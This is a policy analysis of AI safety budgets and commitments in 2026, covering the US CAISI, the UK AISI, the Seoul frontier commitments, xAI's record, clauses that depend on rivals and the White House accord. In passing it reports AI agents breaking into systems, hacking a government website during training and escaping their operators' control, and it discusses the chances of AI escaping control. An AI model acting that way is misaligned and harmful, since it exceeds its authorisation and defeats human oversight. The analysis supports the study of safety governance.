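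Congress had not passed any regular spending bill for 2027 when the fiscal year began on 1 October. A temporary law funds the government until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). CAISI will probably have to wait for a full-year bill to get its increase, if that bill includes it. Another temporary law would prolong the wait. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reported that the White House had already asked for exceptions in the next temporary law, including for munitions and missile defence.

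A separate bill would make CAISI permanent by writing it into law, renaming it again as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to grant the money each year.

The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, called $20 million insufficient for the centre's many duties. He proposed providing $100 million a year and removing the bill's limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both amendments. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that he admitted nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chairman also supported more money, but worried that a larger sum might harm the bill's chances.

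| Yearly amount for CAISI | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | 2026 spending law | In force, and extended for now |
| $28 million | President's request for 2027 | Not enacted |
| $20 million | Bill to make the centre permanent | Approved in committee |
| $100 million | Obernolte's amendment | Withdrawn |

All of these sums are small compared with the developers' own budgets. Anthropic's safety research used perhaps $360 million of computing in the first half of 2026, according to the rough estimate given earlier. CAISI's annual budget is less than 3% of that.

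### Two lost directors and fewer published tests

CAISI lost two directors in 2026 while its budget stayed the same. The government hired the first in April and dismissed them within days. The second resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November, also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that the White House had recently become more involved. Two former officials said that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

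CAISI has not stopped publishing entirely. On 16 October, it issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, together with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. The guidance concerns AI agents that act outside their operators' rules, as OpenAI's did in July, and advises developers to confirm that they have contained such agents before letting them resume work. In November, NIST reported on a workshop about AI incidents and announced further guidance that would involve CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

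The centre seems to have stopped publishing test results for particular models. In late November, the latest assessment on its web page was still of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports on AI systems had stopped. General guidance is useful to developers, but only results for a named model can show the public that a company has released a dangerous model.

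None of this is visible in the budget, which was about $10 million both in the spring, when the centre published assessments, and in the autumn, when it published none. Raising the budget to $28 million would not necessarily bring the assessments back. If each expert costs $400,000 a year, including computing, the extra $17 million could pay for about 42 more people, but they would still need a director who could decide what to test and defend an unwelcome result.

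Published reports are also an imperfect measure of working capacity, because CAISI may still be testing models and giving the results privately to developers or the White House. In that case it can still test, but outsiders can no longer check its findings. Another weakness is that the agreements with developers are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the centre's work can refuse to cooperate.

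### Budget cuts, policy and secrecy

General budget cutting explains the planned dismissals of 2025 fairly well, since the administration chose people by how long they had worked for the government and threatened offices unrelated to AI. But it doesn't explain the proposed increase for CAISI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026), the 2027 request would cut the Commerce Department by 12.4% and the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, by 54.7%. The request would also nearly double the budget of the Commerce bureau that controls exports of sensitive technology. CAISI's proposed increase fits this pattern of cutting civilian science while spending more on national security and competition with China.

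The new name and tasks came from a change in AI policy. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety soon after taking office, and his administration left the institute out of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. NIST's budget briefing says the larger budget would speed up innovation, strengthen American dominance over foreign competitors, and pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats. The $17 million would therefore be part safety investment and part industrial policy, and NIST has not published the split.

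This change redefined the centre's purpose more than it broke a promise, since the government had never promised a fixed level of testing. The pressure came from rivalry with China and the president's opposition to regulation, and a shortage of public money contributed little. Industry did not demand that the centre shrink, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Developers have a selfish reason to want this, because taxpayers would pay for tests that could reassure the developers' customers.

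National security secrecy best explains the missing test results, though this is not proven. Detailed findings about how a model can break into computers could help attackers. National security officials have also gained influence. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, its other leaders come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. None comes from the Commerce Department. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy.

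But the reports stopped by August, so the new force can't have been the original cause. The loss of two directors may have contributed, since an acting head who also runs the rest of NIST has less time to approve sensitive reports. Critics also fear that officials will soften or withhold findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that they have, although secrecy would make it hard to detect. National security could justify withholding details from the public, but it is a weaker reason to leave Congress uninformed, since its committees can receive classified findings in private.

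## The United Kingdom: a flat budget, then an increase after incidents

Britain also founded a testing centre in late 2023, and gave it far more money than CAISI receives. The government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023, and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and tests the most powerful models before developers release them. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, added a team on criminal misuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* quotes Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, as saying that the institute's work would not change.

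### The 2025 Spending Review

The government set AISI's budget for the rest of the decade in June 2025, when money was tight. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had promised to pay for day-to-day spending from taxes and to put public debt on a downward path (HM Treasury, *Spending Review 2025 speech*, 2025). Her first Budget, in autumn 2024, had raised spending by £70 billion a year. Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), expected her to meet her two main rules with only £10 billion and £16 billion to spare (OBR, *Budget delivers large increases in spending tax and borrowing*).

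HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025), however, put the growth of total departmental budgets at 2.3%. AISI was to receive £240 million, or 12% of the £2 billion for the government's AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Doubling that sum would have cost an extra £60 million a year, less than 1% of even the smaller margin. The fiscal rules therefore didn't force the government to hold AISI's budget down, although the same could be said of many other small programmes.

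DSIT (2025) published the yearly figures that October. AISI had £66 million in 2025/26 and would get £60 million in each of the next four years. The table compares AISI with some other organisations that DSIT funds from its research budget.

| DSIT research budget, £ million | 2025/26 | 2029/30 | Change in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Research and Innovation, the main research funder | 8,811 | 9,986 | +13% |
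| UK Space Agency | 668 | 720 | +8% |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency | 184 | 400 | +117% |
| National Measurement System | 130 | 145 | +12% |
| AISI | 66 | 60 | −9% |

DSIT's overall research budget was to grow in real terms. Of the nine organisations and programmes with published figures, only AISI and Britain's contribution to European Union programmes would get less cash in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. The EU contribution would fall partly because a temporary guarantee scheme was ending.

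Inflation makes AISI's cut larger in real terms. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about as much as £55 million did in 2025/26, which is 16% less than AISI's budget that year. To keep pace with prices, AISI would have needed about £277 million over the four years, £37 million more than it was due to receive.

AISI could lose even more working capacity because it competes with AI companies for staff. If the cost of each researcher, including the compute they need, rose by 5% a year, the 2029/30 budget would pay for about 25% fewer researchers than the 2025/26 budget.

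DSIT described the money as enough "to maintain current operations". That could be accurate if the £66 million included one-off purchases, though DSIT did not mention any. But maintaining current operations is a modest aim for a testing centre whose work grows as developers release more models with new and more dangerous abilities. The plan predates any serious incident that showed what those abilities could do.

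DSIT also called its figures a guide and kept the right to move money between programmes, so AISI's budget was not ring-fenced. AISI could at least plan several years ahead, while CAISI has to wait for Congress to fund it every year. AISI's budget of £60 million, about $80 million at October 2026 exchange rates, was also roughly eight times CAISI's.

### The October 2026 Budget

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the government announced more than £600 million for AI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an additional £120 million for AISI and £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million is for monitoring diseases and developing treatments. Another £130 million is for two projects that use AI to find weaknesses in computer systems and defend against cyberattacks.

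Only part of this is safety investment. AISI's testing clearly is, but the biosecurity laboratory will also help with natural outbreaks, which would be a danger even without AI. The government has not said how much of the laboratory's work will concern diseases created with the help of AI.

The effect on AISI depends on how quickly it gets the £120 million. The announcement gives no timetable for the money, although HM Treasury spread £23 million for a new institute on the economics of AI over three years. The table shows three possible ways of adding the money to the 2025 plan.

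| Years in which AISI gets the £120 million | Budget in each of those years | Budget in 2029/30 | 2029/30 budget in 2025/26 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, 2027/28 and 2028/29 | £120 million | £60 million | £55 million |
| Three, 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £100 million | £100 million | £92 million |
| Four, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £90 million | £90 million | £83 million |

If the increase were spread over three or four years, AISI's budget would be at least a quarter larger in real terms than in 2025/26. Spending it over two years would double the budget, which would then fall by half when the money ran out. A testing centre can't easily hire permanent experts with such short-term funding, and might spend more of it on computing and outside contracts instead.

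The money appears to be new. HM Treasury calls it additional, and *Budget Bytes* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade body techUK, describes the AI security funding as "new money". techUK had lobbied for a larger AISI budget, so it had reason to welcome the announcement. But it also said the government had repackaged existing money for quantum technology, which makes its judgement on AI more credible.

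Even if the increase is new money, DSIT could later reduce the £60 million a year and use the increase to replace it. If the whole increase falls within the four years of the 2025 plan, AISI should receive at least £360 million over that time. A smaller total would mean DSIT had used part of the increase to save money elsewhere.

AISI will also have more to do, since its 2025 funding was for existing work and the 2026 announcement includes developing technical standards. It may face more competition for staff because the biosecurity laboratory and the new cyber projects will need some of the same experts.

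### What changed between the two decisions

Healthier public finances do not explain the increase well. According to HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), a conflict in the Middle East had raised borrowing costs, and the OBR expected debt interest to average £14 billion a year more than it had forecast in the spring. The government still met its fiscal rules by £15 billion and £24 billion, wider margins than in autumn 2024. But it could have afforded £120 million in either year, because that amount is small beside any of these sums.

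The risk from AI had become much easier to see. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models came to light in July 2026. In September, it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website during training, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The British government had also used AI to find 500 previously unknown weaknesses in public sector systems, Paul reports in *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics*.

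On 22 October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline because AI had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. In Britain, 32 government services went offline temporarily, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. The announcement came two days later, too soon for the shutdowns to have prompted a package of that size, though they probably made it easier to defend.

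The government does not directly attribute AISI's increase to any of these incidents. HM Treasury says the money will keep Britain "at the forefront of understanding AI capabilities and risks", and describes the wider threats in general terms. The Budget says the risks grow as AI becomes more capable and more widely used.

The closest official link is a separate £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents", according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Ministers would have had little reason to create this unit if AI agents had not already escaped their operators' control. It is reasonable to infer that the same concern helped AISI, but The Straits Times, which presents the funding alongside the incidents, makes that connection without attributing it to the government.

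The increase may also have had other causes. This was the first Budget from a new chancellor, John Healey, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). ITPro also notes that officials had announced one of the cyber projects, the National Cyber Shield, in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so at least part of the package began before the summer's incidents.

The government also expected to benefit from spending more. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes a strategy of acting as an "honest broker" on AI, which would keep Britain relevant even though America and China build the leading models. AISI is central to that strategy because it is the best-funded government body that regularly tests such models. HM Treasury also says that better security will give investors confidence to build in Britain.

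National self-interest can therefore lead governments to spend more on safety as well as less. But Britain had the same interest in being an honest broker in 2025, when it planned to let AISI's budget shrink. The incidents better explain the timing of the increase, because they made neglecting AISI more embarrassing for ministers and higher spending on it easier to justify.

### Credits from OpenAI and Anthropic

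The biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million from two companies whose models AISI tests. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) states that OpenAI will give £100 million in compute and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Model credits are prepaid use of a company's AI, so the laboratory can't spend them on salaries, equipment or a rival's models.

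The headline total of £300 million therefore overstates the laboratory's budget, since only the government's £100 million is cash. The credits are worth their full price to the laboratory only if it would have bought that much AI anyway. If it would have spent £30 million on Anthropic's models, for example, £100 million of credits would save it £30 million and let it run extra experiments it would not have paid for.

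The credits may also cost the companies much less than their stated value. At Anthropic's ratio of revenue to serving costs in the first half of 2026, £100 million of credits would cost it about £15 million to provide. But if the laboratory's work displaced paying customers, which is possible while compute is scarce, Anthropic would lose closer to £100 million in sales.

Access to the models may be worth more than the credits. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict how ordinary customers can use their models in biology, because the same knowledge can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. A vaccine laboratory needs some of that restricted help and could not get it just by paying the normal price.

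The credits go to the biosecurity laboratory, which will be an independent non-profit organisation. AISI's funding increase comes from the government, so the credits do not make AISI financially dependent on the companies it tests. The laboratory's first tasks are to detect biological threats early and speed up the development of treatments, and it has no announced role in approving AI models.

But the laboratory will also study biological risks that AI creates. If its researchers found that one of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models could help someone make a dangerous virus, they would have to report on a company that supplied much of their computing. If they had also built their own tools around that company's models, losing access could stop the laboratory's work, even if it had money for a replacement. The government also intends to attract philanthropic funding, which could pay for models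 from other suppliers and make the laboratory less dependent on these two.

Gifts to a government's projects could also make ministers more reluctant to regulate the donors. There is no evidence that this has happened, and the sums are tiny compared with the national budget. But the government and the donors have close ties. Matt Clifford, who used to advise the Prime Minister on AI, now leads international affairs at Anthropic and publicly praised the new laboratory.

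These offers are getting larger. Earlier in October, the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $250 million of computing power to AI safety research in Britain, according to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). That is about £187 million, more than the entire increase for AISI. Such gifts could greatly expand what researchers can do, but a government that relies on them may struggle to replace them when a company needs its chips back.

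Like CAISI, AISI depends on developers' cooperation, because British law does not require them to let it test a model before release. The additional £120 million will help AISI make better use of the access it gets, but developers will still decide how much access to give.

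## Joint commitments by companies and governments, from Seoul to the White House accord

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their systems before release. Politico reported the following April that three of them had not yet given Britain's AISI that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea obtained more detailed promises from 16 companies.

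Joint commitments should ease the pressure of rivalry, but only if the companies keep their promises and can check that the others do too.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

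The companies also promised to keep investing in their ability to manage risks and to assign "sufficient resources" to the task. The text specifies no sum, share or number of staff, so a company could halve its safety budget and still claim that what remained was sufficient.

| Promise | What would break it | Whether outsiders could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework before the Paris summit | No framework by 10 February 2025 | Yes |
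| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | A framework without thresholds | Usually, unless the wording is vague |
| Stop if safeguards can't keep risks below the thresholds | Continuing to develop or release such a model | Only with precise thresholds and published tests |
| Provide sufficient resources | Too little money or too few staff | No |
| Explain any change of approach in public | A change without reasons | Yes, by comparing versions |

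Each company set its own thresholds and judged whether a model had crossed them. Companies could withhold commercially sensitive details, and the text included no penalty for a breach.

### Who published a framework

The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit watchdog, graded the 16 companies just after the deadline. It found that ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly met every part of the commitment. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B−. The test was strict, since Meta counted among the ten even though it had published a framework days before the summit.

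METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the companies with a published safety policy and describes what each policy covers. Ten months after the deadline, ten of the original 16 companies had one. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi were not on the list.

| Position in December 2025 | Original signatories, out of 16 |
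|---|---|
| Published a policy | 10 |
| Policy has conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Policy has thresholds based on a model's capabilities | 8 |
| Policy has conditions for halting development | 6 |

The six companies with conditions for halting development were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. By summer 2026, the first four had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index did not cover Microsoft or G42.

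For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. No company scored above a C+ overall. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The grades may therefore be harsh, but anyone can check the finding on pause pledges by comparing the old and new policies.

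*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use at any of its peers would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore achieve much of the possible improvement by copying precautions that at least one competitor already accepts.

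A shortage of money is a poor explanation for the missing frameworks, because a small team can write one in a few months and IBM and Samsung could easily pay for that. The commitments apply only to frontier models, so companies that don't train them may have seen little reason to write a framework. Mistral, which came last in the index, told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. That may justify different safeguards, but Mistral could still publish a framework explaining them.

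### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, years after its main American rivals had started. By the Paris summit, it had published only an eight-page draft framework, which covered future models not yet in development. It promised a revised version within three months, missed that deadline in May 2025 and published the final version in August. In July, it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without the safety report that OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish with a major model. It published a short report about six weeks later.

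The final framework relied more than most on numerical test scores, which makes its thresholds easier to check. METR found that it set conditions for halting a release but not for halting development, and that it gave no timetable for testing. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were more critical, because the framework didn't specify who would decide what to do when a model crossed a threshold. They considered the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

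In the institute's index, xAI fell from fourth place in winter 2025 to seventh in summer 2026, and its overall grade from D to F. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They also criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to create sexualised images of minors. Part of the fall may be due to the indicators the institute had added for safety incidents and military use. xAI also did not answer the institute's survey, so it may have done safety work that the reviewers couldn't see.

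According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, two former employees gave The Verge a similar account. One said many people at xAI had become disillusioned with its focus on sexual content and its lack of safety standards. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Both were anonymous and may have left on bad terms. Musk described some of the departures as part of a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution", which does not address the claims about safety.

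This record partly fits the idea that developers who are behind take more risks, which Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment weakly supported. xAI started late, and former staff complained that it was "stuck in the catch-up phase". But one of them said that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and deliberately pushed for a less restricted model. If so, he might have done the same even if xAI had had the best model on the market. Chowdhury gave a similar explanation for the closure of her ethics team at Twitter.

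Meta is a counterexample because it also trailed the leading developers, but rose from sixth to fourth place in the index while xAI fell. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which build some of the strongest models, received the three highest grades. However, the index rewards published tests and policies, which a company with a large research staff can produce more easily. Falling behind may have added to the pressure on xAI, but Musk's views explain its record at least as well.

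### Clauses that depend on rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are stronger.

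Google wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, so it could treat a rival's failure to adopt protocols as a reason not to adopt its own. Some duties in Anthropic's policy also depend on what competitors do.

The case for such clauses is clearest for misuse. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 4% yearly chance that someone uses AI to make a dangerous virus. If OpenAI removed its filters, the chance might rise only to 4.2%, because a terrorist could already use the rival's model. The filters would prevent little harm, but they would frustrate vaccine researchers and drive some of them to the rival.

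The argument is much weaker for loss of control. If two companies each run a system with an independent 5% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 9.75%. Making the second company's system completely safe would cut that chance by 4.75 percentage points, almost as much as the 5 points it would cut if the first company's system did not exist. OpenAI's framework covers self-improving AI as well as biological and cyber risks, so the same clause applies even where a rival's carelessness is a bad excuse.

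A clause of this kind could in theory make a joint commitment more stable. In the earlier example of three developers that share the losses from an accident, each gains $100 million if all three run a safety programme. A developer that drops out gains $133 million if the others continue, but nothing if they respond by dropping out too, so the threat of that response gives it a reason to stay.

But the threat fails against a developer that would drop out anyway. The two remaining developers would each gain $33 million by continuing together and nothing if they both stopped. A clause that lets one careless company free everyone else from their duties could therefore end a programme that was still worth running. The threat also depends on good information, and although companies can see a rival's release, they may find it hard to tell how well the rival has protected it.

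The Future of Life Institute's reviewers worried that these conditions would encourage a race to the bottom. OpenAI's clause requires it to stay above its rival's level of safety, but still lets it drop to slightly above that of the least careful competitor. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause so far.

The Seoul text makes no exception for what rivals do, but it lets companies define their thresholds using "deployment contexts and/or other relevant risk factors". A company could argue that a rival's dangerous release is one of these factors. Instead of stopping at a fixed level of risk, the company would then only have to avoid making the world much more dangerous than competitors already have.

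### What governments did after Seoul

At Seoul, 27 nations also agreed in a ministerial statement to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union endorsed closer cooperation on safety research in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

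The Paris summit in February 2025 produced no shared thresholds. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed its final statement, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry, and he warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian states. He didn't mention the cost to the American budget.

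The British government objected that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Critics suspected that Britain was following Washington, but the American reason was almost the opposite, since Vance feared too much regulation. Neither reason concerned public money, although Britain was preparing a tight Spending Review at the time.

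Cooperation on research has lasted longer. In November 2024, ten members launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco, with the United States as its first chair. The members have since tested models together to compare their methods. In December 2025, they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator.

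The network dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the American and British institutes had already done. Its members presented the change as a focus on the science of testing, not as a way to save money. Better tests are useful to every government, but the network can't require a developer to submit a model or act on the results.

### Calls for a shared slowdown in 2026

More than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked for government help in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories.

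The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, such as ways to verify that every company is complying. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Its main concern was AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone.

Signing the statement required nothing of the companies, and their earlier support for a slowdown was just as cautious. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped together under identical and verifiable terms. Neither company defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide, so neither can break its word until those points are settled.

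On 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who test models from inside the company. The industry would then coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed on the need to pace development and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators.

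OpenAI took a step towards keeping that promise when it chose its four groups of evaluators in November, though their access appears limited. Evaluators are relatively cheap and don't by themselves delay a release. The second and third steps could make a developer lose its lead, and Amodei made both depend on other companies or governments.

The leaders also have a selfish reason to want a shared slowdown, because it could preserve their position. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). This is a good reason to examine who would benefit from each rule, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented. Many of the signatories were researchers with no control over company strategy.

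The government had already shown it could impose delays. That summer, Nolan reports, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. Unlike the promises made at Seoul, these orders did not require the companies' consent. But officials applied them to one company at a time and published few rules, so a developer that complied couldn't be sure its rivals would face the same limits.

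### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- Technical controls monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from breaking into other systems.
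- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and makes sure that managers correct the faults.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. He has rejected broader federal legislation, so the lack of penalties reflects his policy rather than a shortage of money for enforcement. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord legally binding.

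| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 at first, from several countries | 6, all American |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Set up internal controls and audits |
| Outside check | Companies explain whether outsiders take part | Each company hires an auditor |
| Duty to stop | Yes, if safeguards can't keep risks below the company's thresholds | None in the four layers |
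| Penalty | None | None |

The accord provides stronger checks than the Seoul commitments, because an auditor can discover a fault that a company would rather not report. It is weaker on the most expensive promise, which is to stop, because no level of danger automatically requires a company to do so. It also leaves out Chinese and European developers and sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged.

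The accord's terms should be affordable for all six companies. If Anthropic spent $50 million a year on the internal team and the auditor, which is a generous guess, the cost would be about 0.07% of its third-quarter run rate. The cost would be larger if an auditor found a serious fault and the board committee delayed a release to fix it. The companies haven't agreed to a specific delay, so that cost depends on how the committees use their authority.

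The companies and the government began setting deadlines two months after the signing. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories. SpaceX represented xAI because the two companies had merged. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates the White House announced.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
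|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will introduce the technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

None of these deadlines had passed by early December, so it was too early to measure compliance. Several of the steps are also modest. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the White House statement more fully and shows that the companies owe only "a roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls by the end of December. They could meet that deadline before the controls worked.

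Outsiders will be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor and published a roadmap, but judging the audits will be harder because the four layers that Baker Botts describes don't include publishing the findings. If the findings stay private, a company could meet the terms outsiders can check while its auditor warned the board that the controls didn't work.

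## Ways to make a safety commitment hold under financial pressure

Companies and governments can go beyond voluntary agreements, such as the White House accord, by using measures that make a safety commitment easier to check or more expensive to abandon. Each measure works against some kinds of financial pressure and fails against others.

### A compute promise that outsiders can check

OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute had no schedule, and the company later broadened its purpose. A firmer version would have a fixed base, a minimum for each quarter, an outside auditor and a duty to publish any shortfall. Take the earlier example, in which the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 provided 100 units of computing a year and its capacity then doubled annually. The promise could have read:

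> OpenAI will provide at least 80 units of computing over four years for research on aligning superintelligence, following the quarterly schedule below. One unit is 1% of the work that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 can do in a year. An outside auditor will check how much computing OpenAI provides and how it is used. OpenAI will publish the result, including any shortfall, within 30 days of the end of each quarter.

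| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum per quarter | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | |
| Minimum for the year | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 80 |
| OpenAI's total capacity | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,500 |
| Minimum as a share of capacity | 8% | 8% | 6% | 4% | 5% |

The schedule starts low because the Superalignment team had no method ready to run at scale in 2023. The units measure computing work instead of the number of chips, so OpenAI could not meet the target with its oldest hardware.

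Any shortfall would also have to grow over time. When a company's compute capacity doubles every year, compute delivered a year late takes up half as large a share of the total, so the company gains by delaying. OpenAI could remove that advantage by promising to double any shortfall for each year it remains outstanding, an increase of about 19% a quarter.

If the team had received 2 units in its first year, spread evenly, the first quarterly report, in autumn 2023, would have shown half a unit delivered out of 2 owed. Sutskever was still on the board then, and he and Leike could have cited a published figure when asking for the compute, though OpenAI might still have refused.

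A company can defeat a promise to put a set amount of resources into safety research by relabelling ordinary product work as safety, so an auditor must check what the resources are used for as well as the amount. The company can also waste chips on pointless experiments to reach the target, or withdraw the promise. Requiring a year's notice of withdrawal would help, because the company would have to keep honouring the promise while critics, staff and customers responded.

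### A third of research budgets

The best-known proposal for a much larger safety share appears in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), in which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that without faster progress on safety, developers would have to either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who accepted the risk.

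At Anthropic, safety research took about 6% of research compute in the sample week of July 2026. Giving safety a third of the research compute in the first half of that year would have meant spending about $2 billion on it, instead of the estimated $360 million. Buying the extra compute would have cost about 10% of Anthropic's revenue, while moving existing compute would have cut the amount available for capability research by about 29%. The comparison is rough, because the proposal covers whole budgets and includes work on ethical use that Anthropic's figure may leave out.

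The proposal makes more sense as a common rule than as one company's promise, because a developer that gave up so much alone would fall behind its rivals.

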